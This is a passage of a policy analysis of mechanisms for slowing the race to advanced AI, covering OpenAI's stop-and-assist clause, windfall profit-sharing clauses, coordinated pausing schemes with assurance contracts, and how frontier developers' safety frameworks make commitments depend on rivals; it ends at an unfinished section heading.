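Under a stop-and-assist clause, a developer would stop competing and help a rival, whereas a developer that pays into a common research fund continues to compete. OpenAI put such a clause in its 2018 Charter because it feared that the last stage before artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The promise covers any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

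Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, pushed for this clause. According to Tech Brew's description of notes he kept, it was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger under the clause. The veto allowed an investor that stood to profit from OpenAI's success to block the strongest form of assistance.

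In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of a new for-profit company, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. The Charter remained in place after the restructuring, and OpenAI's website still carried the clause on 24 June 2026.

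By then the company had a newer statement of principles. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) listed five, none of which was a promise to stop competing, and did not mention the Charter. He wrote that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right in practice, but OpenAI left the Charter online and did not announce that it had withdrawn the clause. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guide its work. Altman had promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not say whether the new ones replace the old promise.

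In his later statements, Altman favours several companies slowing down over one stepping aside. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September he hinted at a safety pact and said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. Days later he wrote that no single lab should accumulate outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In a statement of 30 November, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI favoured an industry "in which many companies can succeed" over a race with a sole winner. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to put two leading developers' resources behind one project.

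### What the wording leaves open

The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", so OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. It could set a strict standard and reject every rival, since no company scored above a D+ for existential safety in the 2026 AI Safety Index, or set a lenient one and accept any developer with a published safety framework.

It is also hard to judge whether a rival is close to building AGI, because the best evidence, such as the results of unreleased models and the size of planned training runs, is inside the rival company. A rival that wants help has a reason to exaggerate its progress, and the company that promised to help has a reason to doubt those claims if it wants to keep competing. OpenAI's economic definition of AGI doesn't help much, because proof that a system had met it would come only after the race was over.

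The clause also applies only if a rival comes close to building AGI "before we do", so it does not bind OpenAI while OpenAI is ahead. In the same Charter, OpenAI commits to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The better it does this, the less often a rival will be clearly ahead.

"Assisting" could mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over the company:

| Form of help | What the leader could gain | What could go wrong |
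|---|---|---|
| Staff | People who know how to test and secure large models | They may refuse, or leave for a third company |
| Computing power | Safety tests that don't take capacity from its own work | The leader could use it to train faster |
| Model weights | A second advanced model to study and compare | Thieves have another place to steal them |
| Money | Funds for safety work | It adds little if the leader can already raise billions |

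A rival probably couldn't sue OpenAI for refusing to help, because the rival isn't a party to the promise and gave nothing in return. The Foundation controls the for-profit company and could press it to act. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to enforce the promise against a company they help to run. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated the terms of the restructuring, have some power over OpenAI, but either one seems unlikely to rule that a rival such as Anthropic was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve OpenAI's help.

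### Why a company that is behind might help

The clause is meant to change behaviour well before anyone invokes it, because a company that expects to help the leader has less reason to neglect safety to catch up.

Suppose Calder trails Northfield and has a 20% chance of winning if it keeps its safety tests, or 40% if it drops them. Dropping them raises the chance of a disaster that ruins both companies from 10% to 30%. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, keeping the tests is worth 18 to Calder (0.9 × 20) and dropping them is worth 28 (0.7 × 40), so Calder drops them.

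If Calder instead stops and helps, the chance of disaster falls to 5%. With a 30% stake in Northfield's success, Calder values helping at 28.5, slightly more than careless racing. Northfield also gains, because its remaining 70% is worth 66.5, compared with 42 (0.7 × 60) if Calder races carelessly.

OpenAI's clause doesn't provide for any such stake. It relies on the helper caring about a good outcome regardless of who achieves it, which corresponds to low enmity in race models. OpenAI does write in the Charter that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to succeed. With the numbers above, Calder would help without a stake only if it valued Northfield's success at least 78% as highly as its own.

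The promise could make the leader more careful too, since it would have to look safety-conscious to get the help. But if every developer made the same promise, the first to reach the trigger would get everyone else's staff and computing power. That would make being first more valuable, so developers might race harder towards the trigger than they now do towards AGI.

### When several companies are close

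Developers tend to believe they are more responsible than their rivals. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build the same kind of technology in a way they thought safer, so they probably don't think OpenAI would handle it more responsibly. OpenAI's leaders presumably trust their own company more. Each company can sincerely accept the principle that a developer should stop competing and assist a more responsible rival, and still conclude that the other should step aside.

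The suggested trigger also works badly in a close race, which is the kind of race the clause was written to prevent. Suppose Northfield, Calder and Osprey each have an independent 40% chance of building AGI within two years. No project has a better-than-even chance, so nobody has to stop, even though the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 78% (1 − 0.6³).

If the promise did take effect, the rival would have the resources of two leading developers and one fewer competitor to constrain it. OpenAI also promises in the Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", so the two commitments could conflict.

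Investors would probably also object to OpenAI helping a competitor, since they bargained hard for a share of its profits, and they have had considerable influence over the company. The Conversation reports that in late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional for-profit structure.

### The merger approach of November 2023

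The closest thing to a real attempt came after OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. The board approached Amodei about replacing him and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Amodei declined both, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), which cited two people briefed on the matter. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the merger approach was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to take the job, and that it was unclear whether the idea led to serious discussion.

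Neither report links the approach to the Charter, so it is weak evidence about the clause. The board needed a chief executive, and nobody is reported to have claimed that Anthropic was about to build AGI. But the episode shows that a board may have little to offer a rival if its staff leave. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned within days. If Amodei had accepted, Anthropic might have merged with a company that had lost most of its staff.

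No public record shows a developer invoking a stop-and-assist clause in 2026, even though only months separated the leaders. OpenAI may have thought that no rival was close enough, or that none was safe enough, or it may have stopped regarding the promise as binding. The Charter's wording gives outsiders no way to tell which.

### Merger review and directors' duties

Merger law would be an obstacle even for a board that wanted to keep the promise. The Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, whether the buyer acquires a whole company or only its assets. American agencies usually measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Four frontier developers with equal shares would score 2,500, and a merger of two of them would raise the score to 3,750. The agencies' 2023 guidelines presume that a merger is harmful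 if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800. The merging companies could try to rebut this presumption by arguing for a broader market that includes Meta, Microsoft and Chinese developers. A company on the verge of collapse can sometimes sell itself to a competitor that could not otherwise buy it, but a developer that steps aside out of caution would be financially healthy and so wouldn't qualify for this exception.

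Merger review also creates a timing problem. Companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. An in-depth investigation can take about a year, which is half the two-year period in the Charter's example. Meanwhile, the companies must keep operating independently. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million penalty, partly because the buyers had halted the other company's new drilling before the waiting period ended. A developer that cancelled its training runs at a rival's request while regulators were still reviewing their merger could face a similar case.

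Instead of merging, the companies could agree only that one will stop competing and lend the other some staff. They would have to show that this was not an illegal agreement in restraint of trade. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption to start reassuring the public about safety. That is plausible for audits and internal safety reviews, but an agreement to leave the market is much riskier legally.

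Directors also have duties to their own shareholders. Shareholders of an ordinary company such as Alphabet or Meta could sue a board that gave its best technology to a competitor for nothing. OpenAI's for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider society's interests as well as shareholders' and can decide how to weigh them. Under its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the directors may consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security. OpenAI's board could therefore defend a decision to step aside more easily than most boards could. But shareholders would normally have to approve a full merger, and Microsoft's veto would matter if it survived the restructuring.

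Paying the helper's shareholders with a stake in the rival would address many of their objections and give Calder the incentive it lacked in the example above. But it would also make the deal look more like an ordinary acquisition, which would worsen the antitrust problem.

### A clause that outsiders could test

A better clause would settle the disputed points before the company knows whether it is ahead or behind. It could also ask for less than a merger. One version might look like this:

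| Part of the clause | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A developer that a named panel of outside evaluators has passed against a published safety standard in the past six months |
| Trigger | The panel estimates a better-than-even chance that at least one developer will reach a listed set of capabilities within two years |
| Whom to help | The qualifying developer with the best safety score, even if another is faster |
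| Stopping | No training run above a stated size for 12 months |
| Assistance | A fixed share of computing power and a fixed number of staff, for safety work only |
| Return | A fixed share of the rival's profits from the listed capabilities |
| Enforcement | An independent trustee can sue, and can pay out money that the company deposited in advance |

The panel would publish its estimates twice a year, whether or not they met the trigger. Outsiders could then anticipate the obligation, and a company that disagreed would have to say so early. Because the trigger counts all developers together, it would also work in a three-way race like the one above. Since the helper keeps its weights and can resume training after a year, the leader would not absorb its competitor.

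These terms would still need legal clearance, and the panel would need access to several companies' unreleased models. Evaluators have not yet obtained such access, even from developers that have promised it. The forecasts could also be wrong, in which case a company would give up a year of progress for nothing. Few boards would accept that risk unless other companies did too, so the clause would probably have to be an assurance contract.

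## Sharing the profits of winning

Unlike a stop-and-assist clause, a windfall clause lets a company keep competing and costs it little unless it makes enormous profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea in detail and proposes a binding contract between the company and a "distributor", the body that would hand out the money. The distributor could sue a company that didn't pay. OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe's contact address was at the company.

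### What a company would owe

The payment depends on a company's yearly profit before tax, measured as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the schedule below only as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly its current level.

| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of that slice owed |
|---|---|---|
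| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose Northfield makes a profit of $2.4 trillion in a year, or 2% of world output. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. The total is $250.8 billion, a little over 10% of its profit. As with income tax, each rate applies only to its own slice, so Northfield always keeps more when it earns more.

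O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever reached the 20% bracket, and frontier developers are far below it. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts OpenAI's expected revenue for 2027 at $105 billion. OpenAI would owe nothing even if all of that were profit. Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million for the June quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026). Anthropic would need to earn more than fifty times that rate to leave the first bracket.

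The 1% bracket exists partly for legal reasons, since a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding. The bracket also lets the distributor practise while the sums are small.

### Why a company might sign

Promising to share profits costs a company little if it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted to 2019 at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, the payments have a total expected cost of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

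The result depends heavily on the windfall being distant and unlikely. If the payments started in ten years instead of 41, and the chance were 5%, the same calculation would give about $85 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive for this reason, because a company that expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

In return, the company might gain goodwill among customers and staff. One study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. A discount that large seems unlikely in an industry that competes so fiercely for researchers. Protection from governments may be worth more, because a state is less likely to seize a company that has promised its citizens a share, and other countries would object if it did. In 1946 a Belgian mining company that had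 grown rich on uranium for the atomic bomb offered the colonial government in the Congo a large cheque for social welfare, partly because it feared nationalization. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

Directors also need to know that their shareholders can't sue them for signing. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts generally defer to directors' business judgement but expect gifts to be "reasonable". As a guide, they use the tax rules, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this point, the court approved a gift to a museum that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

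Northfield's $250.8 billion would slightly exceed the 10% guideline, and higher profits would put it far over. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day it was signed. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million. Those options eventually brought him $5.3 billion, which would have been an absurd amount to pay him in 2005 if that outcome had been known.

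That argument is weaker now than in 2020, though it still has some force. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible AI mega-sales*). A company would have to earn more than that in a single year to reach the 20% bracket, so directors could still call a windfall unlikely. But they would need to show far larger benefits to justify an expected cost of $85 billion than one of $650 million.

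### How the promise could fail

A company might try to hide its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the cruder methods. The contract can count the profits of every subsidiary, so moving money between them doesn't reduce what the company owes. A company can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, including its debt under the contract. If it sells its AI to a buyer that hasn't signed, the sale price counts as profit.

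Reinvestment is harder to deal with. A developer that spends all its revenue on research and data centres can become very powerful while reporting little profit, and a company in the middle of recursive self-improvement would want to do roughly this anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payment on the company's stock market value instead, since shareholders would resist any attempt to lower it, but a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

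It could also be hard to make the winner pay. A company earning more than 1% of world output would be among the most powerful organizations on Earth, and could outspend the distributor in court or pressure lawmakers. The report's proposed defences include making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor any AI that the company could use in the lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that these measures can't guarantee payment.

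Someone must also choose the recipients, and decide whether to give equal shares to countries or to people. O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to be effective, accountable and legitimate, but also acceptable to the companies, perhaps by giving them some influence over the spending. These aims conflict. In 2012, Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. According to the Indonesian report *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), his foundation donated nearly $400 million in 2025, but more than three quarters went to another non-profit he had founded, which runs a school in Texas.

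Investors may prefer to put their money into a rival that hasn't signed the agreement. To avoid this, the company could pay the distributor, a charity, in shares and sell new investors a class of shares that ranks ahead of the charity's. That would help the company raise money, but each new round would put more claims ahead of the charity's.

A tax would avoid this problem because it would apply to every company in the country, whether or not it had signed anything. Elected governments also have a better claim to decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause. Their best remaining argument is that national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. If an American company wins, an American tax does little for Kenyans who lose their jobs to the company's products.

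### The windfall clause in a race

O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with inequality. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether the clause could also make the race safer. They added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety level is min(1, *D*/*e*), where *D* is its lead and *e* is the enmity between companies.

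Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let *w* measure how much companies dislike seeing the money go to good causes. At *w* = 0 they value the donation as highly as winning the money themselves, and at *w* = 1 they consider it as bad as a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner's payoff is

(1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *w*) = 1 − *tw*

and the loser's is lower by (1 − *t*)*e*. Dividing this gap by the winner's payoff gives the enmity that now drives the race:

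*e*′ = *e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*)

The leader's safety becomes min(1, *D*/*e*′). Losing hurts less when the winner keeps less, so the runner-up is less willing to gamble and the leader can afford more precautions. With a lead of 0.3, an original enmity of 1 and *w* = 0.2, the formulas give:

| Share of the prize given away | Enmity *e*′ | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
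| 0% | 1.00 | 70% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 67% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

The leader gains from giving away most of the prize because doing so makes it much more likely to survive to collect the rest. Its best choice is the smallest pledge that removes all the risk, which is about 74% here. The schedule in the 2020 report is far too mild. It takes about 10% from a company earning 2% of world output, which would lower the chance of disaster by only three percentage points.

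Bova and colleagues also ask when companies would sign. If they sign before they know who is ahead, only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees safety in every case. In the earlier example, two companies have random capabilities and an enmity of 1, and public information leads to a 42% chance of disaster. Both would gain from pledging the whole prize as long as *w* is below about 0.7. At an enmity of 0.5 the race is less dangerous, and the limit drops to about 0.4. In general, companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous.

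If developers wait until they know everyone's capabilities, the limit is 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. For the leader in the table, the limit is about 0.77. A leader so far ahead that it is already taking every precaution has nothing to gain and won't sign.

These results depend on companies caring where the money goes. If a company cares only about its own returns, a donation is worth nothing to it and *w* is 1. The two brackets in the formula then cancel, *e*′ equals *e*, and the clause does nothing for safety however large the pledge. With such companies, the winner would have to pay the loser instead. By the same reasoning, with the same lead of 0.3, giving the rival 41% of the prize would be enough to remove the risk. Real companies probably fall in between, since their staff would presumably prefer the money going to good causes over a catastrophe.

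The model also assumes that everyone signs and that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues address the first assumption by making the clause an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. On the second, they show that companies seldom want to abandon the clause once they learn who is ahead. But the temptation is greater after the race, when the danger has passed and the winner would be richer if it kept the money. If rivals expect the winner to keep it, they will race as though there were no clause.

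Finally, the prize has to be something that a company can divide and give away. A company can do this with profits, but it may not be able to with control over the most powerful AI system in the world, which the 2020 clause leaves with the winner. The clause would do little to reduce racing between people who mainly want to be in charge.

### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI came closest to a windfall clause in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm that limited investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above the limits would go to the non-profit. Each investor's limit depended on how much they had put in, so it could take effect long before profits reached 1% of world output.

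The October 2025 restructuring replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

As a simplified example of the change, suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap and nobody else had a claim. If the company paid out $800 billion, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap and $208 billion with a 26% stake. If it paid out $5 trillion, the non-profit would get $4 trillion under the cap and $1.3 trillion with the stake. The Foundation gave up most of the profits from an enormous success in return for a share of the profits from a more ordinary one, which is the opposite of what a windfall clause is for. OpenAI did say the Foundation would get more shares if the share price rose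 more than tenfold after 15 years, which would offset some of that loss.

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest American charity by assets. It gave about $41 million in 2025, up from $7.6 million in 2024. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

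The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI probably does little to slow the race, because the Foundation gets richer if OpenAI beats its rivals and largely the same people run both organizations.

### Founders' pledges and deals between rivals

No frontier developer has publicly adopted a windfall clause. Google made a modest promise when it filed to go public in 2004, saying it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge lowers what the founders personally gain from winning, and could be worth a great deal now that the company is listed. But Anthropic's other shareholders keep their full share of any windfall, and they are among those who would press the company to hurry.

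There is also no known agreement under which rival developers pool or exchange their profits, though they do trade with one another. Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push* (2026), citing SpaceX's filing, reports that Anthropic is to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, unless either side ends the deal early. The fixed fee gives SpaceX a reason to want Anthropic to stay in business, but it doesn't give SpaceX a share of Anthropic's profits. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models to a coding tool that SpaceX owns, on undisclosed financial terms.

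Google bought a stake in its rival Anthropic as an investment. This is closer to profit sharing, because the stake becomes more valuable if Anthropic wins. But Anthropic gets nothing if Google wins, so it has as much reason to race as before.

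## Promises to slow down if others do

A conditional slowdown would give everyone more time, because each company promises to train or release its models later if its rivals do the same. Sharing profits can make losing the race less painful, but it doesn't provide that extra time.

A promise to slow down if others do has five parts: a trigger, an action, a scope, a duration and a rule for resuming. Suppose Northfield offers Calder and Osprey these terms. If an outside evaluator finds that any of the three companies' models can carry out a major cyberattack without human help, all three will stop training every model above a stated size for at most 90 days. They may start again sooner if the evaluator agrees that their safeguards work.

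A careless choice in any of the five can make the promise worthless. If the action covers only releases, a company can keep using its newest model in-house to build the next one, which is how recursive self-improvement would happen. If the scope is set by the size of a training run, a company can split one large run into two smaller ones. A fixed duration needs no judge, but the 90 days may run out before the safety work is done. An open-ended pause avoids that problem but gives a lot of power to whoever decides when it ends. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

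### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). The trigger is a failed test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead summarizes the scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
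3. The other developers are told, and they stop developing and deploying similar models too. They also hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step gives a developer less reason to test its models leniently. A developer that has to pause alone when its model fails a test loses ground to every rival, but it loses much less if its rivals pause too.

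How much of its lead a developer loses by pausing depends on which models count as "similar." Suppose Northfield leads Calder by 13 weeks when its new model fails, and the investigation takes ten weeks. If Calder's weaker model doesn't count as similar, Calder keeps training and is only three weeks behind when Northfield resumes. If it does count, Calder has to stop because of a danger that its own model may not pose yet.

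The rule for resuming involves a similar choice. If each developer can resume as soon as its own safeguards are good enough, developers will race to finish their safety work. That race would be healthy, provided that poor safeguards can't pass. If all developers have to resume together, the slowest one delays the rest.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who tests the models and who has to stop:

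| Version | Who runs the evaluation | Who must stop | What makes them stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No fixed evaluator; it could be the developer or an outsider | Nobody is obliged to | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A third party that the developers commit to hire | Every developer that signed | A contract among the developers |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | Every developer that hired the auditor | Each developer's own contract with the auditor |
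| Pausing requirements | Whoever the law names | Every developer the law covers | The law |

Public pressure works only if the public hears about a failed test, and a developer that tests its own models may not announce one. A pausing agreement deals with this by requiring each developer to tell the other developers about a failed test. But if each company can choose its own evaluator, it has a reason to pick a lenient one.

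A mutual auditor applies the same tests to every developer and tells the others what it finds. But the developers make their promises to the auditor, not to one another, so if Osprey ignores an instruction to stop, Northfield may have no contract under which to sue. The auditor may hesitate to sue a company that pays its fees. Only a legal duty binds companies that would rather not take part, at least within the country that passes the law. It takes the longest to arrange because legislators must first agree on the tests.

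### How many signatures an agreement needs

Companies negotiating a private agreement must also decide how many of them have to sign before it takes effect. In an example with five developers, if at least four slow down, the lower risk of disaster is worth 2 to each of the five. A developer that slows down with fewer than three others loses 3, because it gives up ground and the danger remains. A developer that keeps racing while the other four slow down also gains ground worth 1, for a total of 3. If fewer than four slow down, racing is worth 0.

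An assurance contract changes these payoffs by releasing everyone if too few developers sign. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff for slowing down or signing, and the second is the payoff for staying out:

| Other developers who slow down or sign | No contract | Contract needing four signatures | Contract needing five signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 0 |
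| Three | 2 or 0 | 2 or 0 | 0 or 0 |
| Two or fewer | −3 or 0 | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 |

Without a contract, a developer may choose to race even if it is confident that its rivals will slow down. Suppose it thinks that each of its four rivals will independently slow down with probability 80%. The chance that exactly three do so is 41%, and the chance that all four do is also 41%. If slowing down gains the developer 2 when at least three rivals also slow down and loses it 3 otherwise, the expected payoff is 0.82 × 2 − 0.18 × 3, or about 1.1. If racing gains it 3 when all four rivals slow down and nothing otherwise, the expected payoff is 0.41 × 3, or about 1.2. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever probability the developer assigns to each rival slowing down, and more confidence doesn't change this because it also makes free-riding more attractive.

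If a contract takes effect only when at least four of the five developers sign, no signer risks slowing down alone, and the worst result of signing is 0. But a developer that expects the other four to sign still does better by staying out. If two developers reason this way, only three sign and the contract fails.

Suppose each developer signs with probability *q*, without knowing what the others will do. Signing pays 2 if three or four of the others sign, and staying out pays 3 if all four do. The two choices are equally good when

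2 × [4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴] = 3*q*⁴

which gives *q* = 8/9. At that probability, the contract takes effect about 90% of the time. If the lone racer's payoff were 4 instead of 3, *q* would fall to 80% and the contract would take effect only 74% of the time.

Requiring all five signatures removes the temptation to stay out, because there is no slowdown to free-ride on unless everyone signs. Signing then never leaves a developer worse off than refusing. But the requirement also gives each developer a veto. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing for some other reason, such as a sceptical board, a contract that needs five signatures takes effect 59% of the time, compared with 92% for one that needs four. A developer could also use its veto to bargain, since the other four stand to gain 8 between them.

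A fallback to fewer signatures doesn't solve this, because if the contract needs five signatures by 1 March but only four after that date, the fifth developer has a reason to wait until 2 March. Counting signatures also may not be enough if some developers matter more than others. Four signatures achieve little if the leading developer hasn't signed, so the contract might have to name developers whose signatures are essential.

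Neither threshold stops a developer from signing and then cheating. Once all five have signed, one that secretly keeps racing gets 3 instead of 2, so the contract also needs a way for each developer to prove that it has slowed down.

### Clauses about rivals in the safety frameworks

No frontier developer has a published contract to slow down if others do, but several mention competitors in their safety frameworks. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a more general promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Even then, Anthropic warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

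The February revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made some commitments depend on what competitors do, and those commitments remain in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

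The new commitments on delay concern "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a "significant lead".
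- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their safety standards.

The situation that worries people most falls between these two. Several developers are close together, and at least one of them is careless. Neither promise applies then, because Anthropic has no significant lead and its competitors are not all careful. The policy doesn't define a significant lead in months. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are only a few months apart, the first promise might rarely apply. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in.

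In April 2026, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This leaves pausing optional, whereas the old policy had contained a commitment to pause.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it may relax its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

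The third condition is the most important protection, but OpenAI itself decides whether it is met. Once one dangerous model is widely available, a second can seem to add little risk. A third developer can then make the same argument, and each company's decision may look reasonable even as safeguards weaken across the industry.

A different rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to a promise to pause. If a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model became the first to reach that level, in cybersecurity, on 1 September 2026. OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework then. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version,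 so both rules may change.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, contains no promise to slow down if others do. Google writes that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. It also considers rivals' public models when deciding whether its own model is safe enough to release. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google thinks its own release probably adds little risk.

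| Developer | What its rivals do | What it may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | They all show that their safeguards are strong | It must match them, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic | They come close enough to end its "significant lead" | Its promise to delay while ahead lapses |
| OpenAI | One releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its requirements, under four conditions |
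| Google | They release similarly capable models with few safeguards | It may treat the added risk of its own release as low |

If Osprey released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, it could weaken restraint at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at once. OpenAI and Google would have grounds for accepting weaker safeguards, and Anthropic might no longer be bound by its promise to match careful competitors. Of the three companies' policies, only Anthropic's requires more caution when everyone else is cautious.

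There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because a careful company achieves little if it loses its place at the frontier and the danger stays the same. But Gan's model suggests that a lab that slows down alone can still reduce the risk noticeably, because its rivals ease off too. A company that will slow down only if its least careful competitor does gives up that benefit.

### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

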